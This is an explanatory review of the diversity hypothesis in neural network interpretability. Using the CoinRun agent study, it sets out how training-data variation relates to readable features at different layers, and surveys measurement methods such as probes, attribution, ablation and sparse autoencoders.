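# Which variation in training data gives readable features, and at which layers

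## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. The network computes many intermediate values between input and output, and some of these track things that people have words for. One value in an image classifier may rise when the image contains a curved edge, and another when it contains a dog's head. A response like this to some property of the input is called a feature. A feature is interpretable if people can correctly describe what it responds to and if its effect on the output makes sense. Many features aren't interpretable, which makes it harder to understand a network by looking inside it.

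The training distribution may partly explain why some features are readable and others are not. This distribution is the range of examples or environments a network trains on, and how often each occurs. In 2020 a team studying an agent that plays a simple video game proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features become readable where the training data vary enough, and only there. Stating it precisely requires some background on image networks, agents and the ways training data can differ.

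### From pixels to activations

The team's agent used a convolutional network, a common design for images. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A game screen of 64 by 64 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, has 12,288 numbers. The first layer of the network has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter that is 7 pixels wide and 7 high, and covers all three colours, has 147 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives one activation. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of activations is a channel, which is in effect a map of where the filter's pattern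 occurs on the screen.

The next layer does the same with the channels of the layer before it. In symbols, the activation of channel *c* at position (*i*, *j*) in layer *l* is

$$a^{l}_{c}(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_c+\sum_{d}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,d}(u,v)\,a^{l-1}_{d}(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where *d* runs over the channels of the previous layer, *u* and *v* over the positions in the filter, *w* stands for the weights and *b* for the constant. A filter in the second layer can thus combine a vertical edge and a horizontal edge into a corner. At each position a layer with 32 channels yields a list of 32 activations, and a feature may be one of those channels or a fixed weighted mixture of several. The mixture is what researchers mean by a direction in the layer's activations.

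Between some layers the network also pools, which here means that it merges each block of two by two activations into one. Pooling and stacking both enlarge the patch of the original image that can affect a single activation, known as its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that patch for a network with a single path from input to output:

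$$r = 1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

Here *k* is the width of a layer's filter and *s* is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The table applies the formula to the five convolutional layers of the 2020 agent, assuming that *s* = 1 for each.

| Layer | Filter width | Channels | Width of patch on a 64-pixel screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| 2a | 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 2b | 5 | 32 | 24 |
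| 3a | 5 | 32 | 42 |
| 4a | 5 | 32 | 78 |

An activation in layer 1a depends on a patch of the screen only large enough for an edge or a small arrangement of colours. In layer 2b the patch can hold a whole object and some of its surroundings, and by layer 4a it is wider than the screen. This is why people associate depth in the network with level of abstraction, meaning how far a property is from raw pixels. Edges and colours are close to pixels, objects are further away, and rules and plans are further still.

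The association is loose, though, because the patch size only sets an upper limit, and a channel in a late layer may still respond to plain blue. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that only a fraction of the theoretical patch has real influence on an activation, with influence falling away from the centre in a bell curve.

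### Agents, policies and values

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its policy turns an observation into a probability for each available action. Its value function estimates how much reward is still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. One network can compute both, as in the 2020 agent, whose last layer has nine outputs for the actions and one for the value.

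The game was CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching saws, enemies or other hazards. The coin is the only reward, so the value function in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay. This helps researchers check what a feature means, because a coin detector should raise the value and a saw detector should lower it.

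### What can vary, and how to vary it

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a game as a collection of levels, each fixed by a "context" such as a random seed or a list of settings. The context can change the starting state, the way the state looks on screen, the dynamics (what happens after each action) or the reward. For questions about features a slightly finer division helps. In a platform game like CoinRun it would run as follows:

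- **Layout.** Platforms, pits and crates stand in different places in each level.
- **Colours and textures.** A crate is brown in one level and striped blue in the next, and behaves the same in both.
- **Object identity.** Some levels contain saws and others walking enemies, and the enemies may or may not always be red.
- **Rules.** The character jumps higher in some levels than in others.
- **Tasks.** One level rewards reaching the coin, another rewards collecting keys and ignoring the coin.

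Researchers have not studied these kinds of variation equally. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. According to the survey, this is because rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and an agent whose goal changes usually needs some signal of what the goal now is. Evidence about varying the dynamics and reward is therefore likely to be scarcer than evidence about varying the starting state and appearance.

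Three techniques produce most of the variation. Procedural generation builds each level with a randomized program, so training can use a practically unlimited number of levels. In a platform game, the program might randomly choose the number of platforms, their heights and the positions of the saws. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) uses the technique for Procgen, a set of 16 games including a version of CoinRun, where it controls the layout, the choice of graphics, and where and when things appear. Procedurally generated levels can still vary little in some respects. The survey lists Procgen as varying only in starting state and appearance, and a program that picks among a handful of backgrounds adds little visual diversity.

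A random seed also sets every factor at once, but testing how colour variation affects a network requires changing the colours while keeping the layout fixed. The survey calls environments that allow this controllable, because they expose each factor as a separate setting. Procgen is partly controllable, since it uses seeds but has options for plain black backgrounds and single-colour shapes.

Domain randomization changes a simulator's appearance or physics at random during training. Below, the term refers to appearance unless physics is mentioned. In a platform game, it would repaint every wall, enemy and coin at the start of each level. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate objects on a table. They gave every surface a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, and varied the positions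 of the lights and camera. Because an object's colour was random, the network could use only its size and shape to find it. The network trained only on crude simulated images, but it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average.

Data augmentation makes extra training examples by transforming existing ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues pasted randomly coloured rectangles over parts of the CoinRun screen, and remarked that this closely resembles domain randomization. The two methods differ in a way that matters for features, because a simulator's code can recolour the coin and nothing else, whereas a pasted rectangle covers whatever is there. Pasting rectangles also cannot produce a new level in which the agent has to jump at a different moment.

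### The diversity hypothesis

The 2020 team's hypothesis treats each level of abstraction separately. It holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a level if the training data are diverse enough there, and only if they are. A coincidence in their own results suggested this. The readable features of their CoinRun agent were in layer 2b, which located objects, and the placement of objects was exactly what the game randomized.

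Their argument for "only if" starts from the premise that a readable feature must be general. "Coin" is a useful description of a channel because it covers coins in any position, in any level. If the agent trains on only a few fixed levels, it can earn as much reward by memorizing details as by learning general knowledge, so training doesn't favour the general feature. For example, a particular background tile might mark the spot where the agent should jump. Someone inspecting the channel that detects this tile would see it respond to scenery and strongly affect the value function for no sensible reason.

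The "if" direction is weaker. The team proposed only that it holds very often in practice, because they suspected that a lack of diversity is usually what keeps networks from generalizing. Variation cannot create a feature that the task has no use for. Even if the clouds behind a platform game differed in every level, an agent that gains nothing from clouds might never form a cloud feature.

The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven", and its wording makes it harder to test. "Tend to" makes it a claim about frequency, so a single network is weak evidence for or against it. "Diverse enough" has no threshold, so a defender can always answer a failed prediction by saying that the data should have varied more. They also listed as open questions how much diversity is needed and what exactly counts as an interpretable feature or a level of abstraction. A fair test has to settle all of these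 before anyone looks at the network.

Later theoretical work has not closed this gap. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives exactly how abstract representations develop during training in a minimal linear network, but it starts by stating that understanding of how abstraction arises "remains limited".

### Existence, readability and generalization

Three properties are easy to confuse: whether a feature exists in a network, whether people can read it, and whether the network generalizes, meaning it performs well on inputs or levels outside its training set.

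A feature can exist in a network without being readable. For example, a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's frozen activations as input, might recover the position of the coin even though no channel in that layer responds only to coins. Methods for finding features, such as sparse autoencoders, do not remove this problem. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that much of the work with them assumes each recovered feature will make sense to people in isolation. This assumption goes beyond the claim that networks represent many things as directions, and it needs its own evidence.

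Generalization is usually the easiest of the three to measure. The common measure is the generalization gap, which is the score on training levels minus the score on new ones. The gap has to be read alongside the scores themselves, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of zero.

A network can also generalize without the feature one would expect it to use. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to complete short sequences of the form ABA or ABB. The feature of interest was a token's role, A or B, regardless of which token filled it. To test for it, they swapped the network's internal code for one role with its code for the other and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. They then made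 the training data less diverse by confining more of the tokens to a single role. Accuracy on new sequences of the kind seen in training stayed near its maximum, but the rate of switched answers fell from 98% to almost zero, so the networks had learned a shortcut based on the tokens themselves.

Whether such a network "generalizes" depends on the test. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the confined tokens, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if all their tokens had been confined in training, while networks with larger vocabularies still passed.

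The reasoning behind the diversity hypothesis is that diverse data lead to general features, and general features are the ones people can read. Plenty of evidence supports the first step. In the Procgen games, for example, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Such results don't test the second step. To show that readable features came with the better scores, researchers have to look inside the network and explain how they judged what they found.

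If the hypothesis holds, the choice of what to randomize in a training environment also determines which layers people can interpret afterwards. Varied layouts might be enough to check that an agent avoids saws because it detects them. Seeing how it weighs a long safe route against a short risky one would probably require varied rules or tasks, which take much more work to build. If the hypothesis is wrong, that extra work may improve generalization without making the network any easier to interpret.

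## Choosing a measure and applying it at every layer

Suppose two teams train the same agent on a platform game with new colours in every level. One team finds that recolouring the coin barely changes the activations in a late layer, and reports that the features have improved. The other finds that a linear probe for the coin's colour scores poorly on that layer, and reports that the features have got worse. Both teams have observed the same thing, and some of the disagreement about the diversity hypothesis arises in this way, so it helps to know what a study measured before reading its result. An interpretable feature is defined as having a correct description and a sensible effect, and few measures cover both.

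### Ratings and pictures

The most direct approach is to show people a feature and ask whether it makes sense. The 2020 team had two researchers rate eight features in each of its CoinRun networks. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and its effect on the value function was reasonable, so a feature that tracked background scenery scored badly.

These ratings address both halves of the definition, but they depend on the rater. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess, because the value function rises more smoothly when a network has memorized how far away the end is. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. A forced-choice test, in which people predict which of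 two images activates a feature more, depends less on the rater's judgment.

One way to make images for raters is gradient-based feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a chosen channel's activation. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, used 20 such steps on agents that control simulated robot arms. They scaled, shifted and blurred the image between steps to discourage meaningless fine patterns, but some remained. On the CoinRun agent, the method produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, and neither more jitter nor a penalty on extreme colours helped.

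Those layers can still have readable features. Dataset examples from layer 2b of the same network clearly showed coins, saws and the ends of platforms. The team found these examples by running a few thousand game screens through the network and displaying the patches that activated each feature most. Their explanation for the difference was that the agent recognized objects by small arrangements of pixels. These arrangements are reliable on game screens, but the gradient steps lead to images unlike any game screen, and the network responds to those unpredictably.

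Dataset examples can't separate properties that always occur together. If every coin stands next to a wall, the same patches fit a coin detector and a wall detector. Less varied data contain more coincidences like this, so features in networks trained on few levels are the most likely to get a confident but wrong label. Drawing the examples for every network from one broad set of levels reduces the problem. What a feature responds to can also depend on position. By collecting the strongest example separately for each position on the screen, the team saw that its coin feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's speed.

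### Attribution at a hidden layer

Attribution divides an output among the activations that produced it. For a hidden layer, one splits the network in two: *A* computes the layer's activations from the screen *x*, and *F* computes the value function from those activations. An obvious method is to multiply each activation by the slope of *F* at that point. This fails when the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients instead average the slope along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

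$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Suppose the value rises one for one with a coin activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the slope is zero, so the obvious method gives the coin no credit. Along the line from 0 to 4, the slope is 1 for the first quarter and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/4. Multiplying by 4 gives 1, which is the amount the coin added to the value. In general, the attributions sum to *F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(0). The 2020 team approximated the integral with ten points on the line.

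The result is a map of which features raised or lowered the value, and where on the screen they did so. The map depends on the starting point. Dai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the input pixels and found that starting from a black image, the usual choice, left artefacts. Starting from the average of many camera frames gave better maps.

The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by two points, the network could add one point for each object, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The agent would play almost identically either way, but in the second case a rater would see the wall lower the value for no apparent reason. Even if the wall feature was perfectly readable, its sign would be confusing because of the correlation in the level generator.

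### Linear probes

When a linear probe predicts a quantity, such as the coin's position, the usual score is *R*², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe's weighted sum of activations predicts. A high score shows that a weighted sum can extract the quantity from that layer's activations.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wide enough layer allows a linear readout of almost any smooth property, even if its weights are random. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point this out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* In their simulation, an untrained network reached an *R*² of nearly 1 at a width of about 100, and the probe's score no longer distinguished it from a trained one. Training did make a difference in DINOv3, a large image model, where probes for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes averaged 0.88 on the trained model and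 0.33 on an untrained copy. But tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the untrained copy's score to 0.66, so a random baseline is only informative if its probe is tuned as carefully as the trained model's.

They suggest reversing the probe as an additional check, which means predicting the activations *f*(*x*) from the properties *z*(*x*):

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\sum_x\|f(x)-Wz(x)-\mu\|^2}{\sum_x\|f(x)-\bar f\|^2}$$

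Here *W* and *μ* are the best-fitting weights and constant, and *f̄* is the average activation. A high forward score with a low reverse score means the property is present but accounts for little of the layer's variation. DINOv3 scored only 0.18 in reverse, and the untrained copy scored 0.02.

Another check is to train the probe on one drawing style and test it on a different one. With the change of style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. This is probably the most useful check for research on training data, because a probe that can locate coins only in familiar colours has not found a general coin feature.

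A probe can also miss information that a layer contains, so a low score does not prove that the information is absent. A layer can represent more properties than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that with a million possible concepts and 100 active at a time, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Language model layers typically have a few thousand.

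A probe may correctly find information that the network does not use. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested this on an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent or a box would next move from it. They then changed the activations so that a probe gave a different answer, and counted how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72.3 (out of 100, with both false alarms and misses lowering the score), but its edits worked only 7.1% of the time. The probe for box directions scored 86.4 and its edits worked 49.3% of the time, a much larger difference between the two probes than their F1 scores alone would suggest.

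### Linear factorization

A network could represent "red square" as red plus square, or as a separate thing unrelated to other red objects. A probe for redness may score perfectly in both cases. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, measure how close a layer is to the additive case. They find one vector *u* for each colour and each shape, and compute how well the sums rebuild the activations:

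$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\|f(x)-(u_{\text{colour}(x)}+u_{\text{shape}(x)})\|^2}{\sum_x\|f(x)-\bar f\|^2}$$

Take two colours, two shapes and two imaginary layers:

| Image | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Layer P has a channel for red and a channel for square. The vectors (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for square and (0, 0) for blue and circle rebuild every row exactly, so *R*² is 1.

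Layer Q has a channel for each combination. The best additive estimate for the red square is the average of the red images, plus the average of the squares, minus the overall average:

$$(0.5,0.5,0,0)+(0.5,0,0.5,0)-(0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25)=(0.75,0.25,0.25,-0.25)$$

This misses the true activations by 0.25 in each of the four channels, for a squared error of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The other three images have the same error by symmetry, so the total squared error is 1. Each image lies at a squared distance of 0.75 from the overall average, so the total squared distance is 3. *R*² is therefore 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

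A probe can identify red in layer Q by adding the first two channels. But if its training examples had left out red squares, the first channel would have been inactive, and the probe would have had no basis for giving it any weight. A probe trained on the same examples in layer P would still work. The factorization test is therefore more informative than an ordinary probe for testing whether a network can handle new combinations.

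The example also shows that 0.67 can be a poor score, since layer Q gets it despite having memorized every combination. With *n* colours and *n* shapes, such a layer scores 2/(*n* + 1), which is only 0.18 for ten of each, so the same *R*² means different things in different datasets. Variation outside the formula also counts as error. If the objects move around the image, for example, a layer that accurately encodes their position scores lower. Uselis and colleagues report this score only for networks they trained from scratch, because pretrained models may encode much besides the attributes under test.

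A perfect score doesn't guarantee readable channels either. Rotating layer P's activations by 45 degrees leaves *R*² at 1, but each channel then responds to a mixture of colour and shape.

### The entanglement score

The entanglement score measures whether a layer's activations depend on visual conditions, such as normal colours and changed lighting. Dai and colleagues calculate it with the soft nearest neighbour loss. They record activations under each condition and reduce them to fewer dimensions. For each activation, they add up its closeness to all the others, where closeness shrinks exponentially with squared distance. They divide this total by the total for activations from the same condition, take the logarithm, and average across activations.

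If each condition forms its own tight cluster, almost all of the closeness is between points from the same condition, so the ratio is about 1 and the score is about 0. If two equally common conditions overlap completely, only half of the closeness is between points from the same condition, so the ratio is about 2 and the score is about 0.69.

Entanglement is desirable here because it means that one can't tell from the activations which condition an image came from. The layer is therefore largely invariant to the change, as domain randomization intends. The term can sound negative because researchers also use it for features that mix several properties. However, a layer that gave the same output for every image would also be perfectly entangled, so the score should be paired with another measure, such as a probe showing that the layer still contains the position of the target.

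### Ablation and weight editing

Ablation tests a feature's effect by removing it and running the network again. If an agent without its saw feature starts hitting saws but otherwise plays as before, this strongly supports the label "saw" in a way that pictures cannot.

The 2020 team removed features by editing weights. For a feature with direction *v*, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

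$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

which deletes the part of the activations that points along *v* and leaves the rest alone. They tested each edited agent on 10,000 levels. Removing the saw feature raised failures caused by saws from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

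The edited agent could still detect saws to some extent. When the team made the saws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent must therefore have had another way of detecting them. Such redundancy makes ablation prone to false negatives, since removing one of two duplicate features may change nothing.

Ablation can also produce false alarms, because an edit may push the activations outside the range that occurred in training. Dai and colleagues advise replacing an agent's memory with its average value rather than zero, which could be a large and unnatural change. Taufeeque and colleagues had a similar problem with the Sokoban agent, which began to act randomly when their edits were too strong.

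### How far to trust sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is useful when single channels respond to several unrelated things. It approximates a layer's activations *x* by a weighted sum of learned directions, *x̂* = *Wz* + *b*. The list *z* is usually much longer than *x*, and most of its entries are zero for any given input. A common version trains to minimize

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

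The first term penalizes errors in the copy and the second penalizes active features. Researchers hope that the directions in *W* are the ones the network uses, but training does not guarantee this. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), features can collapse, duplicate or absorb one another if the constraints and settings are wrong.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as is typical in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

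This is a particular problem for research on training data. Suppose saws are common in one network's levels and rare in another's. If a separate autoencoder is trained on each network's own levels, a saw feature might turn up only in the first network, even if both networks have one. The experimenter would then attribute the difference to the training data when it came from the autoencoders. Training both autoencoders on the same mix of levels would help.

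On two real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions did almost as well:

| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| A language model describes a feature, then another predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single feature predicts a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
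| Editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Versions with completely fixed random directions scored lower on the editing test, at 0.57 to 0.62, so learning does contribute something. But a good score on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests and leave open whether autoencoders themselves are sound.

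Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, came to a similar view of the tests by a different method. Two of the six measures in a standard test suite sometimes gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Most of the others separated similar autoencoders poorly. On several measures, a different autoencoder scored best with each of three random training seeds.

A feature's label can describe what activates the feature or what happens to the output when one changes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, labelled autoencoder features in a language model both ways. Where both labels were reliable, they differed in meaning for 70.7% of features. A rater who sees only activating examples may therefore correctly describe what activates a feature but miss its effect on the output.

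Results from small game agents are more encouraging about the features, but they don't always show that autoencoders are needed. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under one of two rules. The autoencoder features matched both general task concepts and specific actions, such as successfully moving a square to a particular bucket. However, the two rules were closely related, and the evidence from watching the agent play was qualitative.

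In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels already did the job. Each layer of the network has 32 channels per square of the board. The researchers trained autoencoders with many settings and kept those that reproduced over 90% of the variance and gave readable features. Every readable feature they found also existed as a single channel, with these F1 scores:

| Concept | Best channel | Autoencoder feature |
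|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Unsolved targets and boxes | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Agent will move left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Agent will move right | 91.7 | 85.8 |

The autoencoder features for the agent's next move scored an average of 5.9 points lower than the channels. A linear probe using all the channels did about as well as the best single channel. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later analysis of a Sokoban agent with the same design, found many channels that directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, soon or further ahead. Similarly, most of the directions investigators extracted from the CoinRun agent were close to single channels.

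One possible reason is that these games involve few enough concepts for each to have its own channel, which is unlikely in a language model. Checking the channels first therefore makes sense for a small game agent. If an autoencoder finds nothing that the channels lack, describing the agent by its channels is simpler and has fewer ways to go wrong.

### Why scores at different layers are hard to compare

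The diversity hypothesis is about levels of abstraction, so testing it seems to require plotting some score against layer depth. However, the score can rise or fall with depth for reasons unrelated to the training data.

A probe can score higher on a wider layer because it has more inputs, even if the agent's weights are random. If each convolution in the CoinRun agent keeps the size of its input, layer 1a has 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 activations, layer 2b has 32,768 and layer 4a has 2,048, so a probe on the whole layer has 32 times as many inputs in layer 1a as in layer 4a. The same problem arises when comparing networks of different sizes. Among three versions of DINOv3, Kutluozen and colleagues found that the forward score rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Width also affects the entanglement score, because squared distances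 add up over channels and change how quickly closeness decreases.

Probing one position at a time reduces the differences in width between layers, but not the differences in receptive field. At a single position, layer 1a receives information from a patch only 7 pixels wide. If a probe there can't detect whole objects, the patch may be too small, no matter how varied the objects were in training.

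Gradient-based visualizations also depend on the layers before the chosen one, because the gradient has to pass back through them to reach the pixels. If the first layers have memorized a few colour patterns, pictures of later features can come out as noise even when those features are readable by other means. The 2020 team suspected that this had happened in CoinRun, where a lack of visual variety seemed to spoil the pictures at all depths. Attribution instead depends on the layers between the chosen one and the output, so complicated interactions can affect it more at early layers.

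The depth at which features appear also depends on the architecture. In the 2020 team's original network, which had 12 convolutional layers, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features. When the team cut the network to 5 convolutional layers, the object features became concentrated in layer 2b.

The safest comparison keeps the architecture, layer and test images the same and changes only the training distribution. To compare layers within one network, researchers can subtract the score of an untrained copy at each layer, which removes much of the effect of width and patch size. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds before relying on a difference.

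| Measure | Question it answers | Layers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Do people find the feature and its effect sensible? | Any with clear pictures |
| Gradient-based visualization | What artificial image activates the feature most? | The first; later ones only if earlier layers are readable |
| Dataset examples | Which real inputs activate it most? | Early and middle, where patches are smaller than the screen |
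| Integrated gradients | Which activations raised or lowered this output? | Middle and late |
| Linear probe | Can a weighted sum extract the property? | Any, against an untrained copy |
| Linear factorization *R*² | Do attributes combine by addition? | Late, where position matters less |
| Entanglement score | Do activations stay the same when appearance changes? | Any, comparing the same layer across networks |
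| Ablation and weight editing | Does behaviour depend on the feature? | Any |
| Sparse autoencoder | Are there readable mixtures that no single channel shows? | Those whose single channels are hard to read |

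## Varying the layout of levels

Layout is the kind of variation with the most direct evidence, because the diversity hypothesis came from studying it. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the hypothesis in *Understanding RL Vision*, after examining an agent that played a new CoinRun level in every episode. They then trained more agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and compared how readable the features were.

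### One readable layer out of five

CoinRun's generator mostly varies the layout. In the version that Cobbe and colleagues describe, it picks one of three difficulty settings, then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. The graphics vary much less, and the rules never change. The character can be beige, blue or green and the enemies come in several designs, but the game has only a handful of visual patterns overall.

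The agent receives a single screen at a time and has no memory, so the game displays the agent's speed on the screen. Hilton and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion time steps, after which it failed fewer than 1% of levels. Its five convolutional layers feed into two layers, of 256 and 512 units, that combine information from the whole screen. These feed into the value function and action outputs.

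A layer with 32 channels has many possible directions to inspect. The team narrowed them down with a method called non-negative matrix factorization. They ran a few thousand screens through the network and made a table *V* of value function attributions, with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. They then approximated the table as

$$V\approx HW,\qquad H\ge 0,\quad W\ge 0$$

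where each row of *W* is a feature, meaning a mixture of channels, and *H* holds the amount of each feature at each position. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they gave the positive and negative parts of the attributions separate rows. Using attributions instead of activations favours features that matter to the value function. Any percentage of readable features from this study therefore describes a few influential directions, not the whole layer.

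In layer 2b, the third convolutional layer, these features detected objects. The team found it much harder to read the other layers:

| Level of abstraction | Variation in CoinRun | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and textures | A handful of visual patterns | Early layers: mostly memorized arrangements of colours |
| Objects and their positions | A new arrangement in every level | Layer 2b: readable object detectors |
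| Rules and plans | A few simple rules, always the same | Later layers: mixtures of object combinations that are hard to decipher |

Their explanation was that the agent doesn't need to learn anything general about graphics or rules. An early layer can pick out every object by memorizing a few arrangements of coloured pixels, because the same designs keep coming back. A late layer only has to support a few fixed rules, so it can mix objects together in any way that gives good predictions. A general detector is useful only for the layouts, because they are the only part that keeps changing.

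This fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one network, and the team published no ratings for the other layers. Dataset examples and attribution also tend to work best in the middle of a network, whatever the training data. To rule out that explanation, one would have to vary the graphics or the rules and see whether a different layer became readable. Hilton and colleagues retrained the agent with randomly generated sprites (the small pictures that represent objects), but they did so to get better gradient-based visualizations.

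### Checking the features against behaviour

The features in layer 2b explained some of the agent's mistakes. At one point the value function jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step with no coin in sight. The network had misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another point the value fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching grey-blue character as a saw. A coin detector and a saw detector would be expected to make these mistakes, so they support the labels. They also suggest that the detectors rely on small patterns of colour.

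At least one label was less accurate than the dataset examples suggested. The team named a feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and every dataset example for it contains a saw, but on ordinary screens it often responds to platforms with no saw nearby. Dataset examples show only the strongest responses, so they may not show what a feature does most of the time.

The weight edits were a stricter test, and they show how much the saw feature mattered. Deleting it raised failures caused by saws from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, compared with 32.20% when the saws were invisible to the unedited agent. The edit therefore had

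$$\frac{12.76-0.37}{32.20-0.37}\approx 39\%$$

of the effect of hiding the saws. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. Roughly half of its ability to avoid saws must have depended on something the team had not found, even though this was their most readable layer in a well-trained agent.

Hilton and colleagues report these edits only for the agent trained on unlimited levels. Without the same edits for an agent trained on 100 levels, it isn't clear whether that agent has no saw detector or has one that people can't recognize.

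### What happened with fewer levels

For the main test, the team chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Every network completed over 99% of its training levels. Two raters scored each network, always at the same layer, which gave four ratings for each number of levels. The table shows completion averaged over the two networks and readability averaged over the four ratings.

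| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 3.75%, 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6.25%, 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 23.75%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 53.75%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70%, 96.25% |

The average rating rose by about 70 points between 1,000 and 100,000 levels, much more than the 17 points by which the two researchers differed on average when they rated the same network. Every rating at 10,000 levels or more was higher than every rating at 3,000 levels or fewer. Because the architecture, the task and the layer stayed the same, this is good evidence that layer 2b's readability depended on the training levels.

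The imperfect blinding and early stopping described earlier may have exaggerated the rise. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative". The percentages are also less precise than they look. For example, 52.5% of eight features is 4.2 features, so the raters must have given partial credit or combined several judgments.

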